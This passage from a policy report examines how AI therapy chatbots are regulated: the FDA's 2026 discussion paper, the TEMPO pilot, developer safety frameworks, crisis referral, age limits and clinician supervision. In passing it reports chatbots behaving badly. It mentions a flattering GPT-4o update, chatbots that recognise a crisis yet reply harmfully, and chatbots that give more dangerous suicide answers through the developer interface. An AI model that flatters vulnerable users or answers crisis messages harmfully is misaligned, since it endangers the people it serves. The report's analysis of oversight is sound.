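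The committee also doubted that waitlists were suitable control groups and wanted long trials by independent investigators. The published trials don't meet these standards. Therabot's control group was a waitlist, and the lead researcher of the Kai trial works for the company that makes Kai.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's next public step was a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026. It proposes judging risk by how far a program directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. For example, "Slow breathing helps some people" would rank low on both, while "Stop your tablets tonight" would rank high.

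According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA recognises that a message can direct someone without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. The FDA also asks how to treat conversations that shift gradually from information to instructions. These ideas are useful for therapy chatbots, whose influence often builds over several turns.

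The FDA suggests testing a finished product on a fixed set of tasks, much as medical schools examine students, and then confirming the results with real or realistic patients. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

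None of this is binding. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't explain which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part test but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that hospitals' and doctors' groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance.

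### Therapy by phone before authorisation

In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA lets selected companies offer devices to some Medicare patients without the usual authorisation while the companies collect data on patients' outcomes. These devices can include AI therapy. By August 2026, the FDA had chosen four companies, two of which work in mental health.

Limbic, whose earlier tool supported patients in English group therapy, has a new service called Unpacked that treats anxiety and depression through 20-minute phone calls in which an AI voice delivers CBT. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, Fierce Healthcare reports. SonderMind offers an app to accompany therapy or medication. The app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or PTSD, according to MedTech Dive.

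The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency hasn't yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness, so selection for the pilot isn't proof that a product works. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that patients must give enhanced consent. The Illinois law forbids licensed professionals to let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, so it appears to rule out an arrangement like Unpacked even with a clinician in charge.

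### Developers' own rules

AI companies also set their own rules in safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

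The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how difficult this is to measure. Researchers can count petition signatures and small investments, but they have to guess what those imply about how people would vote in an election or handle their life savings. The threshold also concerns harm on a very large scale, so a chatbot could damage a few hundred vulnerable users and still fall far below it.

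OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The 2023 version had listed it as one of four tracked risks, and the company had rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

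This reasoning is defensible for political persuasion, where the measured effects mostly fade and voters hear from other sides. But persuasion is measurable, and a ban on campaigning doesn't stop a model from harming users by agreeing with them. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update nine days after publishing the revised framework. The old category might not have prevented that, because the company's persuasion tests mainly measured how well a model argued. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, which addresses the problem more directly.

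### Crisis referral and age limits

Crisis referral is the most common safeguard in the new state laws and in the products. The tests with simulated users showed that a chatbot can recognise a crisis and still reply harmfully. Studies have measured whether chatbots display a helpline, but they haven't established whether people then call it or whether fewer of them hurt themselves.

The FDA's discussion paper also treats unnecessary referral to emergency services as a risk, because it can frighten patients, teach them to ignore later warnings and waste resources. From July 2027, California will require companies that run companion chatbots to report how many crisis referrals they made. That number could rise because more users are in danger or because a company made its classifier more sensitive, so the number alone won't show whether anyone is safer.

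There is even less evidence for age limits. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, but no controlled study has shown how such a ban affects young people's mental health. It might protect some of them, but others might lie about their age or switch to an app with weaker safeguards. Adults are also at risk, since the typical patient with suspected AI psychosis in the medical-records study was an adult.

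The advisory committee recognised that a chatbot could help young people who face stigma or whose parents oppose therapy, but it wanted large, well-controlled trials and products designed for each age group. Its position is a sound reason to hold back a treatment until someone has tested it on children, but doesn't show that every chatbot should exclude them.

### Supervision, independent tests and monitoring

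Human supervision has some practical evidence in its favour. When Common Sense Media tested the two supervised school products, a person quickly phoned the guardian. But no trial has randomly assigned patients to the same therapy chatbot with or without a clinician watching, so the benefit to patients is unknown.

Companies can also easily weaken supervision by giving each clinician too many patients. At the FDA hearing, a committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a supervision requirement with too few staff. Limbic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that Medicare's payment rates in the scheme are fairly low and that AI lets the company "massively increase" the number of patients it treats. A clinician can read the conversations of 30 patients, but with 3,000 can only respond to alerts. A useful rule would therefore limit the number of patients per clinician.

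Developers who test their own chatbots have an interest in a good result. Independent trials would address this, but they would need access to the product people use. Chatbots answer dangerous questions about suicide more often through the developer interface than in consumer apps, so outside testers can get the wrong impression if the company gives them only that interface. MIT researchers asked the FDA to require companies to open their systems to independent testers, who could simulate crises without involving patients. These simulations would reveal dangerous replies but not whether patients recover.

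Outcome monitoring could detect problems that a short trial misses, especially since companies keep changing the underlying model. But without a comparison group, users' scores can make a chatbot look better than it is, as in the Therabot trial, or almost useless, as in the Kai trial. Companies in the pilot could avoid this by offering the service to eligible patients in a random order and comparing those who have started with those still waiting. The advisory committee had doubts about waitlists, but companies will collect the data anyway, and a waitlist comparison would be much better than none.
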